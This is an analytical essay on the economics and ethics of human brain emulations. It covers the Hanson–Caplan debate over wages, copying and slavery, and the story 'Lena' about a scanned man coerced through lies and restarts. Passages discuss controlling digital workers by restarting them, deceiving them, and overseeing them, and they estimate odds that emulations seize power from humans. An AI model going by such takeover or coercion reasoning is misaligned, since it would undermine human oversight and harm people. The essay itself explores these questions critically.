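Hanson (2011) replied to the paper on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He objects mainly to the superorganism, and some of his points apply much more to the restarted worker than others do.

Hanson's first objection is about scale. Values tend to be more unified within one brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation or the world. Hanson sees no reason for emulations to differ. Even if sharing values became more worthwhile, he expects the groups that share them to grow somewhat, but not to the size of a civilisation. This counts against Shulman's forecasts about world government, but it doesn't affect an accounting firm with a thousand copies of one employee, because Hanson agrees that loyalty works at about that scale.

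Hanson also doubts that shared values are as easy to maintain as Shulman supposes. A mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, so parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences could be difficult. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. All of this is plausible for copies who live for years, but hourly deletion removes the differences without anyone having to find them. In his reply, Hanson attacks this remedy on other grounds.

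He argues that brief copies of a single emulation would innovate much less. If the Leeds copy spent a year on textile firms and the Lyon copy a year on French tax, there may be no easy way to merge them into one person who knew both. A single file chosen for its average performance could be worse at every task than the specialist in that task. This is the strongest objection to the case for restarts. Shulman's idea of saving new states after learning answers part of it, since a firm could keep a textile file and a French tax file. But a copy would still have to run long enough to become a specialist, and the controller would have to test her loyalty again afterwards.

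What each copy learns during her hour is also lost, but that loss need not be ruinous. If an accountant who ran continuously got 1% better every day, she would make up a 3.3-fold disadvantage in about four months, and a controller could keep one such learner and save a new file from her every week. One learner couldn't pick up everything that a thousand different jobs would have taught, so the loss is largest in work where every case is new. Hanson adds in a note that workers who do the same range of tasks would naturally all be copies of one intensely trained emulation. Later, in *The Age of Em*, he described the lost chance to learn as the drawback of using short-lived copies, but he still put the saving at a factor of two or three. His criticism seems only to narrow the productivity argument to short and repetitive tasks and to long ones that divide cleanly.

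Hanson also suspects that selecting for loyalty has a drawback. Genetic and cultural evolution have long been shaping people to fit into loyal teams, and pushing this further would probably weaken some other trait, perhaps mental agility. He doesn't estimate how large the loss would be, and some people are both devoted and clever. The objection applies to superorganisms, not to a controller who restarts an ordinary, self-interested accountant without selecting her for devotion.

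His alternative to devotion is a contract. He notes that farmers have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and that their societies ran on property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy would start life with certain resources and end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself. This would select somewhat for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than a superorganism needs. If he is right, workers who merely keep an agreement could provide most of Shulman's gains.

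A bargain of this kind needs someone to enforce it, but a copy who discovers that the controller has cheated her has less than an hour to complain. The next copy won't know about the cheating. A longer-lived relative, such as the original or a copy who runs continuously, would have to bring the case, and she would need access to the controller's records.

Finally, Hanson argues that emulations would need property rights even if they shared values with their own copies, because other people's copies might rob or enslave them. Once a system of property rights existed, applying it among one emulation's copies would cost little extra. He assumes that the rights belong to the emulations. If the law treated the accountant's file as the firm's property, stronger property rights would protect the firm, and a copy who escaped to another company's computers would legally be stolen property.

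## Hanson's economy of emulated workers and Caplan's forecast of slavery

Hanson's preference for contracts over devotion comes from a forecast he had been working on since 1994. In it, emulations own themselves, borrow money and mostly decide how many copies of themselves to make. Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks most emulations would be slaves. They argued about it on their blogs in the summer of 2016.

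### How copying drives the wage down

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like herself, and the copy would start without her job, her spouse or her paintings. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn some minimum income. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even start life owing the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its fees.

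A lawyer who reasons this way keeps copying herself as long as the wage exceeds her minimum. The wage falls to about the lowest that any one capable lawyer will accept. Many of her rivals lose their work, and copies of her become a large share of all contract lawyers. This happens even if most lawyers find the idea repellent, unless the willing ones are so few that they can agree to keep prices up.

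An invented example shows where the copying stops. Suppose accountants earn $50 an hour, an emulation's hardware costs $1 an hour, and the wage falls with the square root of the number of workers. If n is the number of accountants as a multiple of the number at the start, the wage is

w = 50/√n.

Copying pays while w is above $1, so it stops when √n reaches 50, at 2,500 times the starting number.

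| Accountants for each one at the start | Hourly wage | Left after hardware, per copy | Left after hardware, all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $49 | $49 |
| 25 | $10 | $9 | $225 |
| 100 | $5 | $4 | $400 |
| 625 | $2 | $1 | $625 |
| 2,500 | $1 | $0 | $0 |

The square root is arbitrary, and the final wage doesn't depend on it. If the wage fell with the fourth root instead, copying would continue to 6.25 million times the starting number, and the wage would still end at $1. Under the square-root rule, an accountant who insists on $5 would stop copying herself at 100, and somebody who accepts $1 would supply the rest and take her clients.

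Hanson later added two terms to the wage in an io9 interview, *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*. One is the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and the other is whatever extra it takes to bring a second productive emulation into the same trade. The training term is tiny, since $100,000 of training spread over 2,500 copies who each work 10,000 hours comes to less than half a cent an hour. The other term can be large at first, when perhaps only one good accountant has been scanned. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, but only after technicians have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs and found about a thousand useful adjustments to the software.

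The bioethicist James Hughes called the 1994 forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia". In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), he asks how it differs from social Darwinism, since it weeds out any emulation who might want a union or a minimum wage. Hanson replies that he was predicting this future, not recommending it, and that the only way to keep wages far above the cost of an emulation is to prevent most emulations from existing. In the table's example, a minimum wage of $10 stops the copying at 25, so 99 of every 100 copies who would otherwise have run never do.

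Hanson also asks Hughes who counts as poor. Each of the 2,500 copies earns a fiftieth of what an accountant used to earn, but together they earn 50 times as much. The copies are the poorest people in the economy if counted individually, but may be the richest if counted as a clan (all the copies of one original). Hughes's worry still seems to apply, because a copy who can't afford an afternoon off gets no rest, however much the clan earns in total.

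### Spurs, and who decides to make them

In *The Age of Em*, most of the work is done by spurs, copies that an emulation makes of herself at the start of a working day and ends or retires by the end of it. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works eight hours and then ends uses a third of the hardware per hour of work that she would if she then rested for sixteen hours. This is the same saving as Shulman's, but Hanson expects the accountant to give the order herself because it makes her day's work cheaper.

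An emulated worker might copy herself at nine o'clock, with both copies remembering the decision, and one copy, a "spur", might audit a firm in Leeds and end at five. According to Hanson, emulations would see the spur as "a part of them they choose not to remember" and would not call its ending a death. He had made the same point in 1994, using the comparison to a forgotten drunken evening that Shulman later used.

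Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, doubts that spurs would comply so readily, since each is a fully aware person with an identity of her own. But the reviewer also sees that a spur who gets only as much computing time as her task needs has little chance to plan an escape. The accountant therefore has much the same power over her spur that a controller would have over her, because only the spur has to keep to the arrangement at five, though both agreed to it at nine.

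Retirement is Hanson's gentler alternative. Hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so a spur who retires to a thousandth of human speed would cost a tenth of a cent per clock hour. Each hour she experiences would still cost a dollar, so her retirement is cheap only because she experiences so little. Hanson also expects the era of emulations to last only a year or two by the clock, and in two years a spur at that speed would experience about seventeen and a half hours.

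Who decides whether to make a copy matters more than how long the spur lasts. Hanson says that emulations who can veto copies of themselves would feel more strongly that they own their existence. His model mostly assumes they have this veto, which is the assumption Caplan rejects.

### Caplan's five steps

Caplan began with a June 2016 review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, now on his site Bet On It. He objected that Hanson infers how emulations would behave from how people usually behave, yet expects only a tiny, hand-picked group to supply the copies. Caplan asked why employers wouldn't then choose the most "robot-like" people alive, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In July he set out his full case in five steps.

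Caplan argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. At the start, humans would decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would decide out of self-interest. The only selfish reason not to enslave a worker would then be ignorance of what she can do, especially if the employer has picked her for docility. The employer could find out by making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, then force every later copy to match their results under threat of horrible pain. Caplan expects nothing to free the emulations later, because treating them well would cost more as their numbers grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a rebellion.

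Caplan predicts that a large majority of emulations, though not all, would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He doesn't find the prospect terrible, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. In a 2016 summary on Econlib, an economics site, he asks why mere simulations would be conscious, but gives no further argument. If he is right, nobody suffers and humans become fabulously rich. His forecast doesn't depend on that doubt, so anyone who thinks emulations would be conscious can accept his reasoning and find the prospect horrifying.

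The first of Caplan's five steps is about sympathy, and much of his argument depends on it. On Econlib he says that Americans would not enslave Canada even if it were profitable, and that few would consider it. He thinks emulations would get less sympathy than animals do, and about as much as videogame characters. His evidence is episodes of the television series *The Twilight Zone* in which people's feelings change as soon as they learn that someone is a machine. A reader, Kenny, objected that fiction is very weak evidence and that other stories point the other way. He also asked whether people would really be so harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and write to their representatives.

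Nobody knows how people would react, but the first emulations would have an advantage over videogame characters because they would have families and old colleagues. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either think of emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or have to be killed against their will. This is a good reason to expect that the first volunteers would be promised something, but it gives little reason to expect anyone to keep those promises. Hanson had argued in a 2000 email, *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, that most of the first emulations would be corporate projects. A company would then hold the file from the first day, and that company could later be sold.

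### Four packages of control

Caplan wrote his five steps in reply to *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's summary of what he found in the economics of slavery. Hanson starts by treating control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate rights. Someone who owns all three owns a slave, but owners have historically bundled and used these rights in different ways.

| Package | What the owner does | What the worker keeps | Hanson's examples |
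|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Directs the work closely and forces it with threats of pain | Very little | Rowing a galley, digging silver, picking cotton |
| Mixed control | Sets the job and rarely causes pain | Many details of the work, and some income or status | Household slaves, complex jobs, slaves who could easily escape or sabotage |
| Debt | Collects a fixed payment, a share of income or both | Choice of job, home and way of life | Slaves in southern US cities; sharecropping is similar |
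| Ransom | Sells the rights back | Freedom, often with a debt for the price | Slaves who, alone or with associates, bought themselves out |

Full control works where the work takes little thought and an overseer can see what each worker has done. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs that require attention, initiative and honesty, and in those jobs mixed control or debt produces more than full control. He concludes that "Debt should be good enough" because he thinks that also enslaving the worker would damage motivation and so add little output under either arrangement.

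The accountant's work supports his argument. Her controller can count the invoices she checks but can't easily count the frauds she misses. If the controller tortures her for being slow, she will check invoices faster and miss more frauds. A lender who takes a tenth of her fees doesn't have this problem, because her clients judge her work and she loses money when she does it badly.

Hanson's history is weaker. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that slaves made up between 25% (in Tennessee) and 57% (in South Carolina) of the population of Southern states, not about 10% as Hanson had written. Hansen also denies that historians equate indentured service with slavery. He notes that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves, which undercuts Hanson's suggestion that failures in credit markets might explain why owners didn't convert slaves into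 debtors. That leaves the explanation Hanson already preferred, that full control was especially productive on plantations. But the corrected population figures still weaken Hanson's case, because they show that slaves can be most of the population where a region's main work suits full control.

Debt is also closer to slavery than it appears in the table. Hanson says that about 0.3% of people today are slaves, mostly in debt bondage, and an emulation who begins life owing the price of her own hardware could easily become one of them. If Hanson is right about debt, he has shown that torture would be uncommon, but not that the workers would be free.

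### Two concessions

Hanson never ruled slavery out. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, his first reply to Caplan's review, he writes that he "was careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves". He claimed only that he saw no good reason to expect most ems to be enslaved. His evidence is that most people in history haven't been slaves, even when competition was strong.

The other concession weakens that support. Hanson says that if the law allowed slavery and even one productive emulation were a slave, copies of her could fill a whole sector of the economy. He also says that people in the past mostly got slaves through war, and that slave populations usually shrank between wars because raising a child to working age was too slow an investment. Much of the rarity of slavery may therefore have come from the cost of obtaining slaves. Copying nearly eliminates that cost, so the historical share of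 slaves is weak evidence about the future share. Hanson recognises that the remaining question is which arrangement gets the most out of a worker.

Emulations could be enslaved even if slavery were illegal. In 1994 Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an emulation could secretly run millions more and torture them into slave labour. Unlike a slave trader in 1800, who had to seize each victim, a pirate would need to steal only one. Hanson imagined emulations keeping their hardware inside artificial skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in.

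### Whether threats would work on skilled workers

Caplan and Hanson disagree most sharply about pain as a motivator. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson takes the rarity of physical punishment in advanced jobs as evidence that it doesn't work there. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution if they failed, and built the bomb quickly. Hanson answers that threats help only with routine, physical labour, and that emulations should be compared to the few hundred most productive people in the world, who aren't motivated by torture.

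In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan points out that most research on motivation is about people who are free to leave, so it can't settle what happens when they aren't. He also says that the low output of Nazi and Soviet labour camps proves little, because the camps existed to crush enemies. But his own positive evidence is one group of physicists, who had other reasons to work hard, and their success doesn't show how much fear contributed.

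Slaves in skilled jobs are better evidence, since they couldn't quit either, and their owners tended to treat them less harshly. Hanson takes this to mean that harshness was unprofitable in such jobs. Caplan thinks the owners didn't know what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine slaves in ten, so owners who were unsure where to set the quota used rewards as well. Copies would remove this uncertainty. If fifty test copies of the accountant can each check 40 invoices an hour when their lives depend on it, the controller can demand 40 from every copy and will seldom have to carry out the threat.

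That holds for invoices, but Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's post, objects that an employer can have such good information only if tasks stay uniform over long stretches of an emulation's time. Nobody knows how long it should take to investigate an unfamiliar fraud. The controller could give the same case to two copies and compare them, but that doubles the hardware, which is most of the cost when wages are near subsistence. Test copies therefore strengthen the case for threats where threats were already most useful, in repetitive, measurable work, which includes a good deal of accounting.

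Hanson had also conceded in 1994, long before the argument, that investors might change emulations' values with the equivalent of drugs, "or even torture", rerunning each experiment from an identical starting point. He didn't recommend this and hoped that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it.

### Selecting for docility

Caplan's simplest argument is that docile slaves are cheaper, because the owner needn't spend anything on frightening them. American slave owners, he notes on Econlib, sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and choosing docile people to scan would be faster. But the more docile emulations are, the less their owners need to threaten them with the horrible pain Caplan describes. A world of very docile emulations would therefore contain much less cruelty than his fourth step suggests,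 though it could still wrong them.

Hanson doubts that employers would want docility so much. He reports that psychologists group it with passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and a lack of openness. Of these three traits, only agreeableness makes people better at most jobs. He found no data on whether docile slaves fetched higher prices. He also argues that a long working week doesn't turn people into robots. In his first reply, he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and people still easily recognise them as human.

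In *My Caplan Turing Test*, he adds that employers would make docility their first priority only if emulations rebelled often and at great cost. But frequent rebellion would make slaves a bad investment, and extreme docility would make them poor at creative work, so he concludes that free workers would win either way. This overlooks the middle case, in which a controller wants somewhat docile people and gives up little to get them. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, has the necessary talent, and that talent is unrelated to docility. Choosing only the most docile tenth of them leaves 800 candidates, not far short of the thousand clans that Hanson expects to earn most of the wages, while choosing only the most docile thousandth leaves eight. Employers could probably find enough talent if they just avoided troublemakers, but not if they insisted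 on Caplan's near-robots for every kind of work.

Caplan's fifth step fails without the near-robots, because human owners could rely on keeping their slaves only if selection had made them unusually meek. In his review he warns that human-like emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Over about 100 generations, even a 0.5% chance per generation that they seize human property comes to about 40% a year. At a public debate that October, according to Econlib (2016), Hanson accepted a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year, though he said in a comment there that he had meant "at most" 30%. Both men therefore think human control might well end soon if emulations stay recognisably human.

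### What an owner would gain

An owner's profit is what the worker produces beyond her upkeep. If upkeep is $1 an hour, a stolen accountant earns her owner $49 an hour when the wage for her work is $50, and nothing when it is $1. Hanson told io9 that slavery pays badly when wages are near subsistence, and that "it was higher wages that enticed slavers." One of Caplan's best points, made on Econlib, is that the threat to quit has massive effects on who gets what, but this point applies less when wages are low. The threat matters when there is $49 to divide, but when nothing is left after upkeep, a worker who can quit earns little more than one who can't.

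But low profits per copy would not prevent slavery, because competition keeps profits low in every trade and firms still choose the cheapest method. Suppose free accountants want a little leisure and won't work for less than $1.20 an hour, while a slave costs $1.05 an hour, including 5 cents for guarding. Slave owners can then sell the same work for $1.05, and the free accountants lose their jobs even though the owners barely make money. If fear makes the slaves a fifth less productive, the same work costs owners about $1.31, and free accountants are cheaper. With margins this thin, a few cents' difference in the cost of guarding or poor morale could decide whether the workforce is free or enslaved.

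A reader commenting under *The Future of Slavery* argues that if emulations earn only 0.1% above subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1% uses up the whole gain. But the reader adds that an owner could raise one emulation in a brutally punishing environment and then copy her, which spreads the cost of frightening her over every copy. The later copies would only need to believe in the punishment.

Owners would earn much more by restricting copying. In the invented example, a firm with the only file of an accountant with a rare skill would stop at 625 copies for each original accountant, sell their work at $2 an hour and keep $625 an hour after paying for hardware. That profit would disappear if anyone could copy her. Hanson saw in 1994 that families of copies might agree to limit their numbers for the same reason, and *Racing Toward The Spike* quotes him saying that people who limit their copying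 could turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth". The $625 goes to whoever can veto copying, so the accountant and her copies would be rich if she held the veto, but they may get nothing beyond their hardware if the firm holds it.

The temptation to enslave emulated workers would therefore be greatest early on, when wages are still high and few people have been scanned. At that stage, Hanson's volunteers would also have the most bargaining power and, he assumes, the protection of laws against slavery. The firms that held the first files would already have decided how to treat the people in them by the time low wages made slavery unprofitable.

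### Who would watch the slaves

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. If a human owner checked on an emulation once a day, she would experience about 2.7 years between checks. McCluskey, who estimates the gap at three or four years, compares her to a sailor on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago and doubts that slavery worked well in such conditions. He says the gap would be more like millennia for the fastest managers. He expects companies under close human control to lose to companies whose managers have more discretion, or to companies started by emulations.

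Owners could close the gap by running the accountant at human speed. An hour of her work would cost the same, but it would take a thousand times as long to finish as a rival's. They could instead hire emulations to watch her. Hanson expects fast bosses to manage many slower subordinates, and one trusted supervisor, copied a thousand times, could watch a thousand accountants.

McCluskey thinks emulated managers would feel for emulated workers, as human managers do for human ones. But plantation overseers were human too, and as Caplan says, owners selected them for their lack of sympathy, and a controller could select one such overseer and copy him. Hanson writes that slaves often fared worse under distant owners because the local managers' pay depended on immediate production, and some worked their slaves to death. This is also a worry for emulated workers, because a human owner who gets one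 report every few subjective years would be very distant.

Using emulations as overseers makes it practical to enslave emulations that run at high speed, but it also puts the overseers in charge. Free overseers can bargain with the owner or go into business for themselves, and it isn't obvious why they would keep working for humans. If the overseers are slaves, someone has to supervise them too. The large majority of emulations could still be slaves, as Caplan forecasts, but their masters might end up being other emulations.

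In *Will young ems be created* (2016), the blogger Bayesian Investor treats laws made by biological humans as practically unchangeable from an emulation's point of view. At the accountant's speed, a reform that takes a parliament two years would take 2,000 years of her time. That slowness protects her if the law starts out banning slavery, as Hanson assumes, but if it starts out treating her file as the firm's property, she could wait thousands of years of her own time for it to change.

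### Poor or enslaved

Hanson distinguishes poverty from slavery. An emulation is poor if her wage barely covers her hardware, and a slave if somebody else controls her pain, actions and income. He thinks a poor emulation needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, since comfortable virtual surroundings cost little compared with the emulated brain. A valuable slave might live in more comfort than a poor free worker, and an emulation who owns herself and limits her copying could be rich.

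Caplan asks why owners would leave out hunger and pain when they could use them as threats. That is a fair question about slaves, but it doesn't show that low wages by themselves lead to torture. A free copy earning $1 an hour has little money to spare, but she can refuse to copy herself, change employers if another will take her, and spend any leisure she has as she likes.

Poverty makes these freedoms hard to use. Hanson says that the harder it is to change jobs, the closer a worker comes to being a slave under mixed control. An emulation with no savings who quits her job can't pay for her hardware the next day, so a threat to dismiss her comes close to a threat to end her. He suggests that emulations who fall on hard times could run more slowly and stay free. But running more slowly would reduce an emulation's earnings along with her costs. Savings or charity would last longer in calendar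 time, but a worker whose hour of labour no longer pays for an hour of hardware would still be unable to support herself.

Free and enslaved emulations would also differ in their ability to escape a very bad life. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, so a free copy who finds her life not worth living could end it, or at least stop making copies of herself. An enslaved copy might also find a way to kill herself, but her controller would lose an hour's work and start another copy from the same file.

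## The scanned man in the story "Lena"

In "Lena", a short story published online in 2021, almost anyone can hold an emulation's file, whereas Hanson and Caplan mostly argue as though somebody in particular would hold it. Sam Hughes, a British programmer known as qntm, wrote the story as an encyclopedia entry on MMAcevedo, the first scan of a human brain that runs reliably instead of crashing. Researchers in New Mexico scan Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, on 1 August 2031. He survives and lives another 42 years, during which he sees how people use the file.

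"Lena" is no better as evidence of how people would treat emulations than the episodes of *The Twilight Zone* that Caplan relied on. But it is a good thought experiment, because qntm works out in practical detail how firms might get work from a man who can't remember being asked before.

When the entry is written, between 6.5 and 10 million copies of Acevedo are running at any moment. His copies have lived more than 152 billion subjective years, or about 19 years for every person alive today. Counting illicit modified copies would raise the total roughly tenfold. Ten million copies running at human speed would need 15,200 years to live that long, so either most of them run very fast or there were once far more of them.

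### How he loses the file

At first Acevedo has almost complete control over the copying of his scan. Between 2031 and 2049 research groups make more than 80 duplicates, each with his permission or, from 2043, that of an organisation he founded to manage the rights. His permission matters less over time, because by the mid-2040s researchers can use scans of other people, some of whom set looser terms and some of whom never agreed to be scanned.

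In 2049 it comes out that people have been sharing MMAcevedo, Acevedo's brain image, and experimenting on it without his permission. He tries to stop them, but it spreads further. In a series of rulings, American courts find that he has no right to control how it is used, and it becomes the most widely copied human scan. Acevedo calls being scanned the greatest mistake of his life and says he wants every copy deleted.

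The leak is the most believable part of the story. If each of 80 laboratories had a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance that none of them did would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%, and a single leak is enough. The file also shrinks in the story from about an exabyte to a few terabytes, small enough to carry out of the building on a disk. Acevedo's efforts to suppress it probably make things worse. A reader discussing *Can Data Die*, an article about a picture that stayed in use after its subject no longer consented, remarks that telling people not to share something is one of the easiest ways to spread it online.

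The judges decide whether Acevedo controls the image, so a ruling in his favour would have given him control of everyone started from it rather than freeing them.

### Finding the right lie

In the story, most people scanned after Acevedo wake up disoriented and then panic. Acevedo wakes up cheerful because he was scanned before anyone had learned what scanned people should fear. He wants to know how much time has passed, which experiment he is in and how his original is doing. His innocence makes the file valuable, and the firms that run it keep him innocent by lying to him. They found the best lies by trial and error.

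| What the copy hears | How he responds |
|---|---|
| It is 2031 or 2032 | Suspects something, because his virtual surroundings are too good for the date |
| It is the second quarter of 2033 | Cooperates |
| It is the 2040s or later | Asks complicated questions about politics and society |
| It is 2100 or later | Doesn't believe it, or becomes alarmed |
| His original is overworked and, just this once, couldn't come | Accepts the excuse |
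| His original is dead | Becomes dismayed and reluctant to work |

When a job requires him to know the true year, the firms give him a short, largely invented history of the world and tell him that his original is enjoying a productive retirement.

A copy of Acevedo who suspects a lie can't compare it with what the liar said last week or ask a third person, as people usually can. He can check it only against his memories up to August 2031, his surroundings and the work in front of him. The controller chooses the surroundings and the work, and knows the memories well from talking to earlier copies. An awkward question from one copy therefore helps only the controller, as when the accountant noticed the dates on her invoices.

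Finding a good lie would also be easy. Suppose a controller tries 200 combinations of date and excuse on 50 copies each, and gives every copy an hour to react. That takes 10,000 hours of running time, or ten hours on a thousand machines. The controller can then tell every later copy the story that worked best on earlier copies of the same mind, and each will be hearing it for the first time.

Acevedo could have prepared for this before the scan by agreeing with a friend on a phrase that she would say only if everything was all right. That would work for the first copy, but the controller could record her saying it and play the recording to every later copy, and none of them could tell when it was made.

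General suspicion would protect Acevedo better than a password. If he knew that firms had told millions of copies it was 2033, he should be almost certain that the date was false when he heard it. A file from before anyone knew of the practice is therefore very useful to a controller, but its knowledge goes out of date, as the accountant's knowledge of tax law would. In the story, Acevedo's analytical work declines from the early 2060s because he doesn't understand the society he is analysing. By 2075 his English and Spanish are slightly old-fashioned, and his instructors often have to rephrase what they want.

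### Coercion without the word

Lying to Acevedo keeps him cooperative only for a time. On menial work, such as driving vehicles or operating warehouse drones, his performance drops after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and within another 100 he openly revolts. A controller using Shulman's procedure would restart him long before then. Other scans that firms made specifically for this work stay "relatively docile for thousands of hours".

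Firms use "red-washing", "blue-washing" and "Objective Statement Protocols" on scans that wake in terror. The entry never explains these terms, adding only that Acevedo responds, though poorly, to "red motivation", which many readers take to mean pain. In *Lena by qntm*, a discussion that stickynotememo started on the forum Hacker News, a reader called TophWells argues that the story is partly about how bland jargon can hide the worst tortures. The jargon seems realistic, because an engineer who has to record this step for every scan needs a name for it and has good reason to pick one that won't upset anybody.

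"White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, is much more explicit. A company copies a woman called Greta so that the copy can run her house and make her toast. When the copy refuses, a trainer called Matt leaves her in an empty white room and speeds her up so that three weeks pass for her in a few seconds of his time. She still refuses, so he repeats it with six months, after which she begs for something to do. Later in the episode, Matt tricks a copy of a murder suspect into confessing, and a police officer leaves that copy running over Christmas at a thousand years a minute, or 1.44 million years a day.

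Matt tells Greta's copy exactly what she is, and his method relies on her memory of the six months rather than on deceiving her. If he restarted her from the original file, he would get back the woman who refused to make toast. A restart would help someone maintain a lie, however, because it removes whatever the last copy had begun to suspect.

### Why not save him once he cooperates?

A controller could keep the effect of either method by saving the copy after the method had worked and starting all later copies from that save. The firms in "Lena" apparently don't do this, and instead run a frightened scan through a cooperation protocol at high speed every time they start it. TophWells finds this odd and concludes that the technology makes no literal sense because qntm contrived it for a parable.

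At $1 per subjective hour of hardware, the price in the earlier wage example, six months alone in a white room would cost about $4,380 for 4,380 hours. Nobody would pay that before every eight-hour shift, but a firm that paid it once and started 10,000 copies from the saved result would add 44 cents to the cost of each copy.

A firm might repeat the protocol because a worker who has just been through it may be too exhausted or ill to do skilled work for long. Similarly, the copies of Acevedo in the story who spent subjective years learning new languages came out tired or rebellious. A firm might also want to change what it tells the worker for each job. These reasons could explain some of the repetition, but they hardly explain why a whole industry would treat it as standard.

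The gap barely matters for Acevedo himself, because he needs no protocol. The entry lists his "duty cycle", apparently the share of his running time available for work, as 99.4%, so a better saved state could recover at most the remaining 0.6%.

The gap makes "Lena" less believable as a picture of an efficient industry, but a more efficient industry would be at least as hard to escape. If a controller could save a copy after he accepted a lie, the lie would have to work only once. If 999 copies out of 1,000 saw through the claim that it was 2033, the controller could delete them, save the one who believed it and run him ten million times. Saving would also spare millions of copies from red-washing, because only one would have to go through it, but every worker started from that copy would remember it as having just happened to them.

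A more serious doubt about the story is whether anybody would want the labour. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin wrote in 2026 that AI systems already match or exceed the fictional emulations at many of their jobs, including translation and report writing. Brains didn't evolve for such work, and Belkin thinks using a simulated one to write computer code makes no more sense than using a human brain for long division. On this view, digital slavery won't happen, because it would be inefficient.

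Belkin's argument is equally strong against most of the work Acevedo does and against Hanson's economy, in which emulations do nearly everything. But it doesn't cover uses that need a human mind. The first laboratories in the story want Acevedo as an experimental subject, and a person they could restart at will would remain just as useful for testing drugs, advertisements or interrogation methods, however good AI became. The argument also doesn't cover people with no economic motive, such as the police officer in "White Christmas".

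### What the author says it is about

About a year after the story appeared, qntm published an essay called "'Lena' isn't about uploading". He says the story is disturbing because of appetites that people already have, and that whether an upload counts as human is beside the point. The story presents a business's ideal, in which workers "cease to be perceptible to you as human" and the employer can stop thinking about pensions, parental leave, lunch breaks and even pay. He points out that people already treat some groups as less than human. His main example from working life is Uber, where, as he puts it, drivers work for an algorithm and the algorithm works for the executives.

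Some readers objected that Uber drivers choose the job and can leave it, while Acevedo can do neither. This is a very large difference, since being unable to leave is much of what makes his condition slavery. But qntm's point about employers doesn't depend on that difference. A manager who deals with workers only through software can ignore their exhaustion without disliking them, whether or not they are free to quit. Another Hacker News reader, nullc, thinks partial control may even be harder to recognise as wrong than the total control in the story.

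In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one reader admits to missing the point, and another defends fiction that speculates literally about future problems. The thread also quotes qntm telling people who resist his interpretation that readers may "have an opinion about what a thing is about, but I do too". His interpretation leaves out the literal reading's point that restarting workers from a file would erase the memories that help them resist, whatever the employer's motives.

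### Lena Forsén and Henrietta Lacks

The story's title refers to a real image file. In 1972 *Playboy* published a photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, and engineers at the University of Southern California soon scanned part of it as a test image. According to Belkin, it appeared in thousands of image-processing papers before falling out of favour in the 2010s. Nobody had asked Forsén, who had agreed to pose for a magazine, about using her picture in engineering research. In the 2019 documentary *Losing Lena*, she said she had retired from modelling long ago and that it was time she "retired from tech, too".

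One MetaFilter reader immediately thought of Henrietta Lacks, who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in early 1951 with a painful lump on her cervix. Hackaday's *Henrietta Lacks and Immortal Cell Lines* (2018) describes how doctors cut slivers from her tumour during radium treatment, without her knowledge, and used the cancer cells for research. The cells kept growing and became HeLa, which *Performing HeLa*, an article on plays about her, calls the first immortal human cell line. Laboratories worldwide still use it. According to C-LAB's *Subtle Technologies* (2012), taking cells without permission was standard practice at the time, and researchers later used hers for polio vaccine tests and for work on cancer and in vitro fertilisation.

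MMAcevedo spreads much as the photograph and the cells did. Researchers obtain something for one purpose, find that it works well and pass it on. Once enough of them have it, being able to compare results gives them another reason to keep using it. By then, the person it came from would have to persuade a whole profession to stop using it.

But neither a photograph nor a dish of cells can suffer, so these cases are poor evidence about whether people would keep using a copy who begged them to stop. Lacks died in October 1951 and probably never learned what had happened to her cells. Forsén could object in public, and in 2024 the IEEE Computer Society, a major publisher of engineering research, stopped accepting papers that used her picture. A copy of Acevedo can object too, but only the people running him hear him, and they can restart him.

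## The volunteer who agrees before being copied

Acevedo lost control of his file against his will. Suppose instead that a woman called Ines sells the use of hers. She signs a contract that lets a firm start a thousand copies of her, have each one check insurance claims for an hour, and then delete it. The firm pays Ines $10,000 and scans her without harming her, and she goes home. The first copy wakes and remembers signing, but when she hears what the job is, she refuses to do it and wants to go home too.

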